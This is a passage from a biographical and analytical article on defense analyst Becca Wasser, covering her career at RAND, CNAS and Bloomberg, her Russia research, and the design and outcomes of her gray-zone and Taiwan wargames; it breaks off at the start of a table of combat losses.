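# Becca Wasser: Career and Work in Defense Analysis and Wargaming

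## Education, posts and the institutions she worked for

Becca Wasser is an American defense analyst known for designing wargames. Since August 2025 she has led defense analysis at Bloomberg Economics, the research service of the news and data company. She was on staff at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for the five years before that, and remains an outside affiliate with the title of adjunct senior fellow. Before joining CNAS, she was a senior policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. CNAS describes her current research as covering the future of warfare, particularly the US weapons industry, the use of AI and autonomy in military operations, and deterrence.

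### What a wargame is

Wasser defined a wargame in The Washington Institute's *Alumni Spotlight* (2025) as "a group of people making choices and having to live with the consequences" in an artificial setting. The players meet in a room or on a video call and decide what they would do in a made-up conflict, without moving any real troops.

In a typical game, the designers write a scenario and divide the players into teams. The scenario is usually a crisis set some years in the future, with a cause, a date and a list of the forces on each side. By convention, Red plays the adversary and Blue plays the United States. Some games add a Green team for other countries, as RAND did for Europe in a game about gray zone tactics, which are hostile acts ambiguous enough to avoid setting off a war. The teams confer separately and each submits a move. The staff who run the game, called the white cell,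 compare the moves and decide what happens, a step called adjudication. They then tell the teams the results, which carry over into the next round, so a team that fired its best missiles in the first round doesn't have them in the second.

A tabletop exercise, or TTX, is a lighter version. It is usually short and mostly discussion. Teams choose a course of action, and the staff tell them how it turned out.

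Outsiders have most reason to question a game's adjudication, because a different ruling can change the course of the simulated war. The white cell can rule by expert judgment, written rules, dice or computer model, and many games mix these. In *Like Your Brain Has Just Gone to the Gym* (Dougherty, Wasser and Gilliam, 2020), a US Army War College podcast, Wasser's CNAS colleague Chris Dougherty described a fairly loose system. The operational games had a rule set, but if a player objected that the designers had a weapon wrong, the staff would discuss it and usually change the model. When the pandemic pushed games online, teams entered their moves in slide decks and the staff worked through them afterwards. Dougherty admitted that this made it hard to adjudicate in the open. Players sometimes asked what had happened to a move, and in some cases a file had failed to share.

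In an article on the CNAS website (2024), skeptics of digital wargaming complained that users cannot access the underlying algorithms. Wasser's own reservation was that digital wargaming "takes some of the human decision-making element away," a serious loss given her definition of a game.

Designers also sort games by purpose. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Thinking Like a General*, an account of a 2023 workshop, uses the common division into analytical and educational games. Dougherty explained on the podcast that an analytical game explores a problem, such as a new way of fighting, while an educational game gives people an experience on the theory that they will understand it better than they would from a slide. A class can learn a lot from a game that went oddly, but an analyst who wants to draw a conclusion has to ask whether other players would have done the same. Dougherty said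 that CNAS ran computer models behind many of its games to check that an insight did not depend on luck or on one group's random choices.

Dougherty recalled a childhood full of board games and computer games, but Wasser told the same interviewer that she had never been much of a game player. She said she had mostly played make-believe, inventing stories for dolls and toy cars, and that she still gets to do a little of that in the storytelling side of wargaming.

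### Degrees and posts

Wasser's published biographies omit her graduation years and the years she started at the Washington Institute, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and RAND. The table therefore gives a date only where an announcement or a dated record supplies one.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| No date published | BA, international and global studies and Islamic and Middle Eastern studies | Brandeis University |
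| No date published | MS in foreign service, with distinction | Georgetown University, Walsh School of Foreign Service |
| No date published | Research assistant | Washington Institute for Near East Policy |
| No date published | Research analyst | IISS, in Washington and Manama, Bahrain |
| Until 2020 | Senior policy analyst by the end of her time there; also liaison to the Army headquarters staff for operations and plans | RAND Corporation |
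| By June 2020 | Adjunct instructor, undergraduate course on wargaming | Georgetown University |
| June 22, 2020 (announced) | Fellow, Defense Program | CNAS |
| October 25, 2022 (announced) | Senior fellow | CNAS |
| By June 2024 | Deputy director, Defense Program | CNAS |
| August 19, 2025 (announced) | Lead for defense analysis | Bloomberg Economics |
| By December 2025 | Adjunct senior fellow | CNAS |

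Two press releases, CNAS (2020) and CNAS (2022), date her appointments as fellow and senior fellow. The date of her promotion to deputy director is less clear. She had the title by June 2024, when the Hoover Institution's *Oral history interview with Becca Wasser* (2024) was recorded, and was then also on the staff of a congressionally appointed commission on defense strategy. An undated conference biography, CNAS's *Becca Wasser*, lists her as a senior fellow but not as deputy director, so some time probably passed between the two promotions. It also lists her as still teaching at Georgetown, which means that she taught the course for more than two years while working at CNAS.

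Wasser (2025) announced the Bloomberg job on the social network Bluesky, writing that she had "recently joined," so she started a little before August 19. CNAS was already calling her an adjunct in *The Astronomical Cost of Defeating ‘Any Foreign Aerial Attack’* (2025), a notice of a Bloomberg interview that December.

She appears to have held both positions through the autumn of 2026. CNAS's *U.S. Missile Stockpiles Under Pressure* (2026) listed both titles in July. A CNAS listing for September 22 shows her discussing the Iran conflict for Bloomberg Economics, and another, for a BBC World News interview on October 14, gives her title as adjunct senior fellow. The October listing appears beside CNAS's notice of Foreign Policy's *German Military Power Needs to Go It Alone* (2026).

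### Where the biographies disagree

Wasser's master's degree is almost certainly in foreign service. The CNAS biographies list it that way, as does *Becca Wasser*, an Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) page from her RAND years. The Washington Institute's profile, which differs from the other sources on several points, lists security studies instead. The CNAS and AGSI biographies share so much wording that they probably go back to one text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But they name the degree, the school and the distinction, and an interviewer could easily confuse the degree with Georgetown's separate Security Studies Program.

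The profile also puts her master's before her job at the institute. The other biographies do not give an order, and because the profile gets the degree's subject wrong, its order is unreliable.

The profile, published on August 12, 2025, lists her as "Deputy Director of the Gaming Lab" at CNAS. She announced her move to Bloomberg a week later, so the interview most likely took place earlier in the year. The title seems to combine two jobs, deputy director of the Defense Program and head of the Gaming Lab, the group that designs and runs CNAS's games.

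Sources describe her as the lab's lead or co-lead, depending mostly on the year. In December 2020 the War College podcast introduced her and Dougherty as co-leads. By October 2022 CNAS was writing that she had "co-established and now leads" the lab. The Hoover record of June 2024 and MITRE's *Becca Wasser*, a speaker biography from her time as deputy director, also list her as lead. The current CNAS biography goes back to "co-lead," which could refer to the early arrangement or to a later one that CNAS has not described. She appears to have helped found the lab, shared the running of it at first, and become its sole named head by the autumn of 2022. That year the lab staged a game about Taiwan for NBC's *Meet the Press*.

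### Conferences before games

Wasser told the Washington Institute, a think tank on American policy in the Middle East, that she was part of "the 9/11 generation" and that the attacks shaped what she wanted to do. She studied the Middle East at Brandeis, then went to Washington, where the institute hired her as a research assistant. According to the institute, she learned about foreign policy, writing and running events there.

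Events were a large part of Wasser's next job, at IISS, a London-based research institute. She worked on two of the main defense gatherings it hosts, the Manama Dialogue in Bahrain and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, where ministers, military chiefs and analysts give speeches and meet privately. According to AGSI, she managed regional security conferences and workshops in Asia and the Middle East while also analyzing Middle Eastern political and security developments.

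She gives this work a surprising amount of credit. She told the institute that she liked to think she got her jobs by being smart and able to argue, but that half of it was being organized, knowing how to run events, and being able to "craft a conversation that leads to real insights." An interview with a first employer's alumni newsletter encourages gratitude, but her claim fits what she had said about games five years earlier, when nobody was asking about her early career.

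Wasser said on the War College podcast that finding players meant asking for recommendations, cold-calling offices, watching for new names in print, and persuading newcomers to come back until they were comfortable. This is the same kind of work as organizing a conference, and so is some of the work of managing players once they arrive. Players often "fight the scenario," the trade's term for arguing with the premise instead of playing, and Wasser said that CNAS met more of this than usual because its scenarios were unfamiliar. Someone has to get a room of confident people past these objections without steering them toward the answer the designer would like.

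Conferences would not have taught her how a missile defense works or how to adjudicate an air campaign. For that she credits RAND.

### RAND and CNAS

RAND operates four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which exist to assist the government and each have a government sponsor. One works for the Department of Homeland Security. The other three work for the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War): one for the Secretary's office and the joint commands, one for the Air Force, and one, the Arroyo Center, for the Army.

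The Army has a good deal of say over what Arroyo studies. According to RAND's *About Arroyo*, the center dates from 1982 and is the Army's only FFRDC for studies and analysis. The Under Secretary of the Army and the Vice Chief of Staff chair a committee of Army leaders that gives overall guidance, reviews the annual research plan and approves individual projects. RAND describes the analysis itself as independent and objective. The arrangement gives the Army researchers who know its problems over many years and can also help at short notice, but it also means that the client approves the question before the analyst starts on it.

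According to CNAS's 2020 announcement, Wasser's work at RAND included designing and leading wargames for the Defense Department and the Army, and leading research for both of them and for the Air Force and the State Department. The 2022 announcement adds the intelligence community. The Army and the Air Force each have their own center at RAND, so she probably did not work only in Arroyo, the Army's center. Her liaison post was with G-3/5/7, the Army headquarters office for operations and plans. The biographies do not say how long the post lasted or what it involved.

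CNAS is a smaller and more public institution. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and it describes its purpose as shaping the national security debate "in Washington and beyond." CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a staff of 45 to 50 and an operating budget of $13.6 million for fiscal year 2023. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the arguments in Wasser's reports there belong to her and her co-authors.

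No single client approves CNAS's research plan, but CNAS has to raise the money for its work. It lists individuals, corporations, foundations and governments among its supporters, and companies can sponsor specific research programs. CNAS requires in writing that it keep full control over whatever a donor pays for, and it publishes a list of donors each year. These self-imposed rules address control over the text, but they can't settle whether the need to attract sponsors affects which subjects get studied. Readers also have to look up who funded a CNAS report, whereas the client for RAND's Army work is clear.

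RAND and CNAS also write for different audiences. RAND says its federal centers produce studies that help their clients, and a RAND analyst can succeed by persuading officials in one Pentagon office. CNAS writes for policymakers, experts and the public. In 2020 Wasser said that all of the Gaming Lab's games were unclassified, and gave this as a reason to try scenarios outside the standard set that defense officials already knew.

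Wasser told the Washington Institute that she "gained technical depth" at RAND, where she worked with every branch of the military, the Secretary's office, the State Department and allied governments. At CNAS, she said, she honed her craft and began explaining her ideas to a broader audience. She also began to look beyond the perspective of a single service or the Defense Department and consider the effects on industry, allies and policy as a whole. She said that when she worked at the Washington Institute, she would have thought it crazy that she would become a defense analyst who talks about military operations.

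## Research and game design at RAND

### Russia in the Middle East

Wasser's Middle East research at RAND included three pieces on Russia. Russia had begun air strikes in Syria in September 2015 to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power, and some analysts saw this as the start of a wider return to the region. In *Russian Strategy in the Middle East*, Sladden, Wasser and colleagues (2017) examined Russia's relations with the region's other states. They doubted that Russia had a regional plan with a clear goal. It seemed to pursue whatever short-term economic, military or political advantages it could, and to reduce its rivals' advantages where possible. Most of its relationships were transactional, and Middle Eastern governments used them partly to send a signal to the West. Russia lacked the means to do much more, and the success of any Russian strategy depended mostly on those governments.

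In a 2018 RAND commentary, *The Limits of Russian Strategy in the Middle East*, Wasser and Ben Connable wrote that Russia could deal with Iran and Saudi Arabia at the same time because it asked for no ideological loyalty. But partners drawn by convenience could also leave when it suited them. In their team's workshops, they found that leaders in the region saw Russia as a threat to their Western ties, a second-best substitute for the United States, or a practical necessity. Only Syria had a consistent strategic relationship with Moscow, and Connable and Wasser called even that one "shaky."

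In a paper of her own, Wasser (2019) argued that what made Russia's approach work in the short term would limit its depth in the long term. In *A Friend to All is a Friend to None*, the American officers Hamilton, Wilde and Wimberly (2021) summarized her view that Russia depended on openings others created and resources others supplied. They also pointed out that Russia had met its aims in the region this way with few resources, including, by RAND's estimate, fewer than 4,500 military personnel in Syria.

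Christine Wormuth, then at RAND, cited the 2017 paper in testimony to the House in May 2019. The introduction to the Jamestown Foundation's essay collection *Russia in the Middle East* criticized a recent RAND study for saying that Moscow both had a strategy and lacked one. The study is not named but is probably the 2017 paper. The complaint is a little unfair, since a government can act consistently without having an end goal. The more useful disagreement was over what would happen next. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Middle Eastern Position in 2025* (2018), Stephen Blank argued that Moscow was following a strategic plan and had won a position extending well beyond Syria that would make it a major actor for years.

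Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, just before Blank's target year. Anna Borshchevskaya wrote in an expert survey, *The State of Russian Influence in the Middle East* (Borshchevskaya, Gaber and colleagues, 2025), that Russia then had to withdraw most of its military equipment from Syria and kept only a nominal presence at the port of Tartus. By August 2026, Russia no longer decided outcomes in the region but could still act as a spoiler, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Russia's Fading Leverage in the Middle East* (2026). This is close to what Connable and Wasser expected in 2018, when they wrote that Russia could at best keep a few relationships, make some money and complicate Western policy.

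The 2018 commentary was right about the result, but partly for reasons it did not give. It does not mention Ukraine, where the war absorbed much of the money, military capacity and attention that Russia might have spent on Syria. Assad also lost a civil war rather than tiring of Moscow, as a transactional partner might. Later events support the argument better. Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had good reason to resent Russia for protecting Assad, but he kept up relations for practical reasons, which meant that a Middle Eastern government was deciding how much of a position Russia would have.

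Other analysts expect a recovery. In *Russia’s New Middle East Strategy*, Borshchevskaya and Tavares (2026) called Russia "poised for a resurgence." Their longer paper, *After Ukraine* (2026), sets out the evidence. Russia supplied 81 percent of Algeria's weapons imports between 2017 and 2021, 44 percent of Iraq's and 41 percent of Egypt's. Russia's trade with the United Arab Emirates has grown nearly sixfold in five years. They expect buyers to want the weapons Russia has improved in Ukraine, provided the war pauses or ends without punitive terms.

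Some of this fits the 2017 paper, which predicted that longer-term economic, energy and arms deals would overtake diplomacy and military intervention. But the arms figures count against the 2018 claim that the region's states could start and stop these relationships at will, with little strategic harm. An army that trains on Russian tanks and hires Russian contractors to maintain them can't change suppliers in a year or two. Wasser and her co-authors seem to have been right about who held the power in these relationships, but too quick to treat them as temporary.

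### Two larger studies

RAND published two of Wasser's longer reports after she left for CNAS. *The Air War Against the Islamic State* (2021), which she wrote as lead author with Tarini, Haberman, Zeman and others, is a history of the American-led air campaign from August 2014 to March 2019. The Air Force sponsored the report. The team used official records, two datasets on strikes and sorties, and interviews with more than 50 people who took part in the campaign.

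The team concluded that heavier bombing might have helped slightly but probably would not have defeated the Islamic State much sooner, contrary to what critics of the campaign argued. Local forces did the fighting on the ground, so their abilities and interests shaped what aircraft could do. Strikes on oil and cash hurt the group's finances less than planners had expected and could not affect its main source of strength, which was territory. The campaign also used up precision-guided weapons, because commanders relied on them to avoid killing civilians. The team advised the Air Force to share these weapons more efficiently among regions and to work out how to use its second- and third-choice weapons safely.

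The other report, *Crossroads of Competition* (Wasser, Shatz and colleagues, 2022), compared American, Chinese and Russian activity in the Middle East for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The team compiled data on leaders' visits, trade and arms transfers from 2009 to 2018 and interviewed Chinese and Russian officials and experts. China mostly wanted economic access and Russia was mostly concerned with security, so the two rarely interfered with each other. The team advised Washington to be selective about which activities it tried to counter, partly because countering everything would be expensive. Like the Russia papers, the report concluded that the countries of the region would ultimately determine which outside efforts succeeded.

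### Why the team wanted fixed rules

Wasser's best-documented game from these years dealt with Russian pressure on a different region, the Balkans. *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (2019), by Wasser, Oberholtzer and colleagues, describes how they built it. The sponsor was the Army headquarters office where Wasser also served as a liaison.

The team first had to agree on what "gray zone" meant, since people were using the term for anything from election interference to the seizure of territory. They defined gray zone tactics as ambiguous political, economic, informational or military actions, aimed mainly at public opinion, that advance a state's interests while avoiding retaliation, escalation or outside intervention. *Competing in the Gray Zone* (Pettyjohn and Wasser, 2020) treats these as tactics instead of a phase of conflict because Russia uses them at every stage, which makes it hard to tell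 where such a phase would begin or end.

Most political games are free-form. Teams discuss a scenario and decide what to do, and experts judge the result with few written rules. The designers had run such games and disliked their inconsistent rulings, unfocused discussion and lack of limits on players' choices. They wanted a structured game, with physical pieces and rules that determine outcomes. They did not yet understand the problem well enough to write good rules, so they used looser games to learn what the rules should be.

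The designers began with matrix games, in which teams argue for and against an action, and an umpire uses the arguments to set the odds of success and then rolls a die. If Red wanted to hack French voting machines, for example, it had to explain why this would work, and Blue and Green might reply that France mostly votes on paper. These games gave them a long list of possible moves and a first idea of what made each one succeed.

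They also left players struggling to set priorities or form a coherent strategy, because teams had all of Europe to choose from. Umpires ruled differently on similar actions, sometimes within the same game, and everyone had trouble keeping track of what had happened and where.

For the semi-structured second version, the team added a menu of actions, a board with pieces, and rules of thumb that gave each action a starting probability. Players could still argue for raising or lowering that probability. This helped, but actions and results still varied too much to compare, and the board did not solve the tracking problem.

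The final version therefore had fixed odds, a timeline for recording moves, and a smaller map. Players in the earlier games had identified the Balkans as vulnerable, and Russia had used a wider range of tactics there, including violent ones, than in Western Europe. The team put the actions on cards. CNA, another research organization that designs wargames, had proposed card-driven games about irregular war in 2006, partly because cards let players hide their options.

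### How the Balkans game works

Red tries to expand Russian influence and divide NATO. Blue and Green try to protect their allies, and all three teams are supposed to avoid war. Red starts by choosing three targets from ten countries: Albania, Bosnia, Bulgaria, Croatia, Kosovo, Macedonia, Montenegro, Romania, Serbia and Slovenia. The white cell tells the other teams which three Red chose, and the rest of the game is limited to those countries.

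Each country has four scores, from −2 to +2. They rank the ten against one another, not against a world standard.

| Score | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Whether the public and elites favor Russian or Western policies | Opinion polls, ethnic ties, NATO and EU membership, democracy indexes |
| Governance | Whether public institutions can provide basic services, including law and order | Indexes of governance, state fragility and corruption |
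| Economic dependence | How far the economy relies on Russia | Trade figures and Russian investment |
| Media freedom | Whether journalists can cover politics safely and without state interference | Freedom House press ratings |

Two more counters track NATO unity and the stability of the Russian government. The designers admitted that they included the second partly for balance. Destabilizing Russia was not a Western goal in the game, but Red needed something to worry about at home.

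Teams play their cards on two tracks, one divided into three-month turns and the other into years. They use the yearly track for efforts that need time, such as a propaganda campaign or training a partner's police, and the three-month track to react. Each track takes a limited number of cards because governments have limited resources. Teams can change their long-term plans only at set times.

One Red card reads "Encourage Unrest with Polite People," after the Russian nickname for the unmarked soldiers who appeared in Crimea in 2014. Suppose Red has chosen Bosnia and lays this card face down on the three-month track, while Blue and Green lay down theirs. Red has to supply a story about who will protest and why, because neither is on the card. In the designers' example, there are protests in Sarajevo, apparently the work of ultranationalist supporters of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part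 of Bosnia.

The teams then turn over their open moves and explain them, but covert cards stay face down. Blue and Green can see that Red is doing something secret in Bosnia without knowing what. The white cell decides whether they find out, and Bosnia's governance score affects the odds. Finding out doesn't stop the unrest, so Blue and Green still have to play a card against it in the next turn.

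The white cell determines whether the unrest takes hold using a table of odds on the card, adjusted for Bosnia's governance and political polarization. A weak government is less able to restore order, so a low governance score helps Red. If the action succeeds, that score falls further. The white cell confirms the new scores only after resolving every card, so a successful Western effort to strengthen Bosnia's institutions could cancel the damage in the same turn.

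If nothing cancels it, Bosnia becomes more vulnerable to the next attempt to cause unrest. Western training also becomes less likely to work there, because the rules assume that weak governments absorb help badly. Serious unrest can also leave a country unstable, and Blue and Green must then use further moves to restore order, for example by building up the local police or sending in peacekeepers.

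Actions in the game have a baseline chance of success between 5 and 40 percent, depending on conditions in the target country. For example (this calculation is not in the RAND report), suppose Red tries the same action twice and the attempts are independent. At 5 percent each, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent (1 − 0.95²). At 40 percent, it is 64 percent (1 − 0.6²). Red would therefore usually need fewer attempts to succeed against a vulnerable country than against a resilient one. In the actual game, the other teams can change the odds between attempts.

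### What the West can deter

RAND's *Competing in the Gray Zone*, a companion study by Stacie Pettyjohn and Wasser, combined the games with wider research on Russian tactics. Pettyjohn and Wasser sorted the tactics by whether they were violent and whether they had a specific target, according to NSI's *Gaming Gray Zone Tactics* (2020), a summary of their February 2020 talk. For example, everyday propaganda is nonviolent and diffuse, while an attempted coup is violent and aimed at a particular result.

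According to the findings listed in the Information Professionals Association's *How to Counter Russia's Gray Zone Tactics*, NATO and the EU probably cannot make Russia give up nonviolent tactics but might deter the more aggressive ones. Deterrence prevents actions that have not started, but Russia already uses everyday tactics constantly, so the West would have to compel it to stop, which is harder. Wasser said in the talk that threats to retaliate against nonviolent acts were not credible and that NATO often couldn't agree on what would justify a response. Publicly blaming Russia did not change its behavior enough either.

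She recommended making the targets more resilient instead, with civilian organizations leading the response to nonviolent tactics. She favored deterrence by denial against violent tactics, which means convincing Moscow that an attempt would fail. The study found that the Balkans and Russia's former Soviet neighbors, or "near abroad," were particularly vulnerable, but that the Baltic states and Western and Central Europe were not.

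Pettyjohn and Wasser also suggested that the West was winning this competition without realizing it. The games only weakly support so broad a claim. The last version covered only the Balkans, rarely ran past three simulated years, and had no detailed model of combat. Without telling the players, the designers planned to end play if a team started a war, so the games could show what experts would try short of war but not what would happen if deterrence failed.

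### Can rules handle politics?

Critics of structured political games have long argued that combat may be regular enough for tables and dice, but that politics and economics are too complex to model with numbers. The RAND team traced this view to a 1959 article by Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, and the view explains why free-form games became the default.

The designers replied that the label "gray zone" was newer than the tactics. The diplomat George Kennan had lectured on "measures short of war" in 1946, and researchers had since studied many of the individual methods. A designer could therefore write a simple rule for each one without a theory of politics as a whole. If there was little evidence that a method worked, the rule could give it a small effect. The game decided elections, for example, by a random draw that outside interference could affect only slightly, because the team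 had found no conclusive evidence that Russian meddling had ever changed a result.

They also relied on openness. The rules were on the cards, so a player who thought an assassination was too likely to succeed could say so, and the white cell would change the odds if convinced. The designers claimed only that their rules matched the research and the players' knowledge and gave every game the same starting point, not that the rules were correct.

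This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrary rulings, but a weaker check on accuracy, because the players were RAND experts who had probably learned from much the same literature as the designers. If that literature was wrong about propaganda, few people in the room would have noticed. The team had also switched to fixed rules for consistency, and changing them during play gives up some of it.

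The designers acknowledged considerable doubt about the probabilities. They worried that players would take the results as predictions, so they explained the game's limits before and after each session. They also warned that errors could compound where a result depended on several factors. To use invented numbers, if a plan needed three successes in a row and the table gave each a 40 percent chance when the true figure was 30 percent, the game would put the plan's chances at about 6 percent when they were actually under 3 percent.

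The last problem was that the results depended on the players, which better numbers would not have solved. Different people can make different moves with the same cards and odds, and someone who plays twice has learned from the first game. The designers therefore did not call their games experiments, even though another white cell could repeat the rulings.

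## Running games at the CNAS Gaming Lab

CNAS opened the Gaming Lab on October 14, 2020, less than four months after announcing Wasser's appointment, and put her and Chris Dougherty in charge. In the launch announcement, CNAS (2020) listed three kinds of work: operational wargames about fighting a future war, strategy games that include diplomacy and economics, and looser exercises to draw out what experts think. The Lab has since run games on Iran's possible use of weapons of mass destruction and, with help from the public, on a crisis in the East China Sea, but CNAS lists more games about Taiwan than about any other subject.

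Keeping the games unclassified affects who can play, who can read the results, and which scenarios the Lab can try. Dougherty said on the War College podcast that he was about to run a game with American and Taiwanese players together. He had long wanted to do this because US officials have difficulty working directly with Taiwan's government. A think tank can also invite company executives or a television crew, and publish an account afterwards. But the designers have to use public information to estimate how well weapons work.

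Dougherty, a former Army Ranger, had worked on wargames with the Defense Department and at another think tank. He used games to look for new ways for American forces to fight, but admitted that the players often didn't cooperate. People who had spent 20 or 30 years on the old methods would start by suppressing the enemy's air defenses, as in the Gulf War, although earlier games had shown that this failed. He said he was sometimes tempted to force them to try the approach he wanted them to explore, but that would have biased the analysis. Ed McGrady, an adjunct with 30 years of wargaming experience, warned the two of them off designs he had already seen fail.

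Stacie Pettyjohn, who wrote the gray zone study with Wasser at RAND, became director of the CNAS Defense Program, which houses the Lab. She worked with Wasser on the Lab's two best-known Taiwan games. Andrew Metrick, a fellow in the program, joined them for the second.

### The semiconductor game

Wasser ran one of the Lab's first strategy games online in April 2021. She wrote the report on it with Martijn Rasser, who directed CNAS's technology program, and Hannah Kelley, a research assistant. The team wanted to know how China might gain control of Taiwan's semiconductor industry without starting a war, and what the United States and Taiwan could do about it. Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to a CNAS press release (2022). Wasser had studied a similar question at RAND.

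In the game described in CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), thirty people from government, industry and civil society played as the United States, China and Taiwan. The scenario began in January 2025, after corrupted code had stopped production at three plants owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge chips. Nobody knew whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack. The plants stayed shut for two months, and the world ran short of chips.

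The game ran for four turns, each covering a year, and ended in 2029. For every move, a team had to name an action, a target and the effect it wanted. China could, for example, hack the air filters at a TSMC plant to stop it from making its most advanced chips. The staff decided whether each move worked, using rules they had written and a simple model of the industry. Successful moves changed five measures: public sentiment, technology levels, the financial health of companies, chip output and chip demand. Changes in public sentiment could affect a team's later resources. Random events added problems.

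The authors concluded that Taiwan wanted to remain the dominant chipmaker because it saw the world's dependence on its factories as protection, a "Silicon Shield." The United States and Taiwan disagreed about how to secure the supply of chips, which gave China an opening. China was likely to combine economic, political, informational and military pressure, which neither Taiwan nor the United States could stop alone.

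The game's design made some of these results likely. The staff gave each team different objectives and gave joint actions better odds than solo ones, so the players had conflicting interests and a reward for cooperating before anyone moved. The game is better evidence of how experts thought the pressure might unfold than of how much cooperation would help. The authors acknowledged that they had run it only once, with one set of players, and that it represented a single possible future. To compensate, they compared the results with how the three governments had actually behaved.

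### Taiwan on television

NBC filmed the Lab's next major game, "Dangerous Straits," at its Washington bureau in April 2022 and showed it on *Meet the Press* programs in May. The scenario was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027, after a new government in Taipei sought permanent independence.

CNAS (2022) lists two members of Congress, Mike Gallagher and Mikie Sherrill, among the players. They played on the Blue team with Dougherty and retired Air Force general Mike Holmes, under CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy. Wasser played on Red with several China specialists, and Pettyjohn led the white cell. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty then wrote the report together, so they knew firsthand why each side had acted as it did, but Wasser and Dougherty were also assessing a game they had played in.

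Red's first and hardest choice was whether to strike American bases. Striking them would give the invasion a better chance but make war with the United States certain, while the United States might stay out if Red left them alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* gives the fullest account of what followed. Red seized Taiwan's outer islands and attacked American bases in Japan, Guam and the Mariana Islands. The two air forces fought over Taiwan without a clear result. Blue spread its aircraft across the region and attacked ships and ports, but did not strike targets deep inside China.

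Red later struck air bases and fuel depots in Australia, then bases in Hawaii and Alaska. When the invasion still went slowly, it set off a nuclear weapon over the eastern Pacific as a warning. Blue carried on. Pettyjohn said Blue seemed to think Red was bluffing, and that the speed of the escalation surprised her most. After three rounds, Red held much of northern Taiwan but had lost many ships and aircraft. Both sides had used most of their best munitions in the early rounds, and a ground war was about to begin.

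The main conclusion of CNAS's *Dangerous Straits* (2022) was that neither side would win quickly, with neither likely to have the upper hand after the first week and a long war probably following. The report also warned that China might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or detonate one as a demonstration, despite its no-first-use policy. In Government Matters' *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022), Wasser said that nobody felt they had won or lost.

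The game supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. It lasted about five hours and stopped before the ground war, so the players never had to decide whether to keep fighting for months or negotiate. The authors reasonably inferred a long war from the position at the end, when both sides were still willing to fight but needed to rearm.

### Would China attack American bases first?

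Much of the escalation followed from Red's opening attack, which some experts thought was a mistake. Flournoy called the strikes on bases in allied countries strategic blunders because they practically guaranteed that Japan and Australia would join the war. David Deptula, a retired general who once planned for Taiwan's defense, called Red's early aggression "unrealistic" and contrary to what is known about China's strategy.

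Joel Wuthnow of the National Defense University, who led Red, replied that his team expected Japan to support the United States whatever happened, so it made sense to strike early, when striking was easier. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then the Air Force's head of strategy, agreed that China had such an incentive and compared it to Japan's in December 1941. He also said that the game "rhymes" with the Air Force's own more detailed wargames, which is some reassurance about the game's use of public data.

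Neither side of this argument could prove its case, because the players were Americans guessing at the reasoning of Chinese leaders. If Deptula was right, the game made the war spread too fast.

The nuclear warning raises a similar doubt. Seitz and Ji wrote in *Wargaming Taiwan* that, in their experience, players use nuclear weapons more often than real leaders probably would, because nothing real is at stake. A later set of CNAS exercises partly supports the 2022 report. According to CNAS (2023), the Red teams saw little advantage in using nuclear weapons early, although they were willing to threaten it. In one exercise, Red used a small nuclear weapon against Guam after Blue attacked the Chinese mainland.

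### What a television audience might conclude

Responsible Statecraft's *MSNBC's China war game ends with calls for more weapons* (2022) criticized participants in the televised game for discussing more bases, a NATO-like alliance in Asia and an end to "strategic ambiguity," the US policy of not saying whether it would defend Taiwan. The article argued that these steps might provoke the war they were meant to prevent, and that Washington should put as much effort into gaming diplomacy as into gaming war.

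CNAS's stated aim was to find ways to deter an invasion. But its game started after deterrence had already failed, so it could show only whether a new base would be useful once the fighting had started, not whether the base would discourage China or alarm it.

Viewers might also take the scenario as a forecast. Seitz and Ji warned that people absorbed in a game can start to see its scenario as the most likely one. The year 2027 made this easier, because American officials and analysts were already discussing it as a possible invasion date. The near date also helped the designers. Holmes said the game used weapons already in the Pentagon's plans, which made it more realistic than one set ten years later with technology that might never exist.

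Wasser herself did not expect an invasion in 2027. In August 2022, two months after the report came out, she played in another Taiwan game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also a Washington think tank. Strobel (2022), in *War Game Finds U.S., Taiwan Can Defend Against a Chinese Invasion*, quoted her as saying that in 2027 China was "unlikely to have the ability to successfully launch an amphibious invasion." She thought 2036 was more likely. If China could not invade in 2027, she said, that suggested it would try another approach.

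### An evening with the House committee

In 2023, Gallagher became chairman of a new House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the committee asked CNAS for a game of its own. The game took place in the Ways and Means Committee room on the evening of April 19. The Associated Press, which observed it, described maps and markers like those of the board game Risk under a chandelier.

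*Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023) explained to the committee a week later how the exercise had worked. The members of Congress all played on the Blue team, as National Security Council officials advising the president, while Wasser and Metrick played China. The game was again set in 2027. Beijing had demanded talks on unification, Taipei had refused, and an invasion was about to start.

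Blue first had to settle on a diplomatic approach and choose from three military and economic strategies, with CNAS staff as advisers. Its choices covered the first three days of the war:

- **Military:** Blue spread air, ground and undersea forces along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Bombers flew from distant bases to attack the invasion fleet.
- **Economic:** Blue imposed sanctions on several Chinese state-owned banks and implied that more would follow.

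Red bombarded Taiwan and American bases, then landed troops by sea and air. It also sold its US government bonds to disrupt the markets and banned exports of consumer electronics to the United States. By the end of the third day it had more than 30,000 troops on Taiwan.

The second move covered the next three days. Blue kept its military strategy and increased the economic pressure. Red continued the invasion and stopped exporting older types of chips and the explosive materials used in American weapons. The players then ran out of time, six days into the war, and neither side had won.

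CNAS used two kinds of model to work out the results. The combat models were deterministic, which means that they left nothing to chance: the same moves by the same forces would always produce the same losses. The economic model was stochastic, so chance affected the outcome, and the same sanctions might have done more or less damage on another night. The combat models produced these losses:

| | United States (Blue) | China (Red) |
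|---|---|---|
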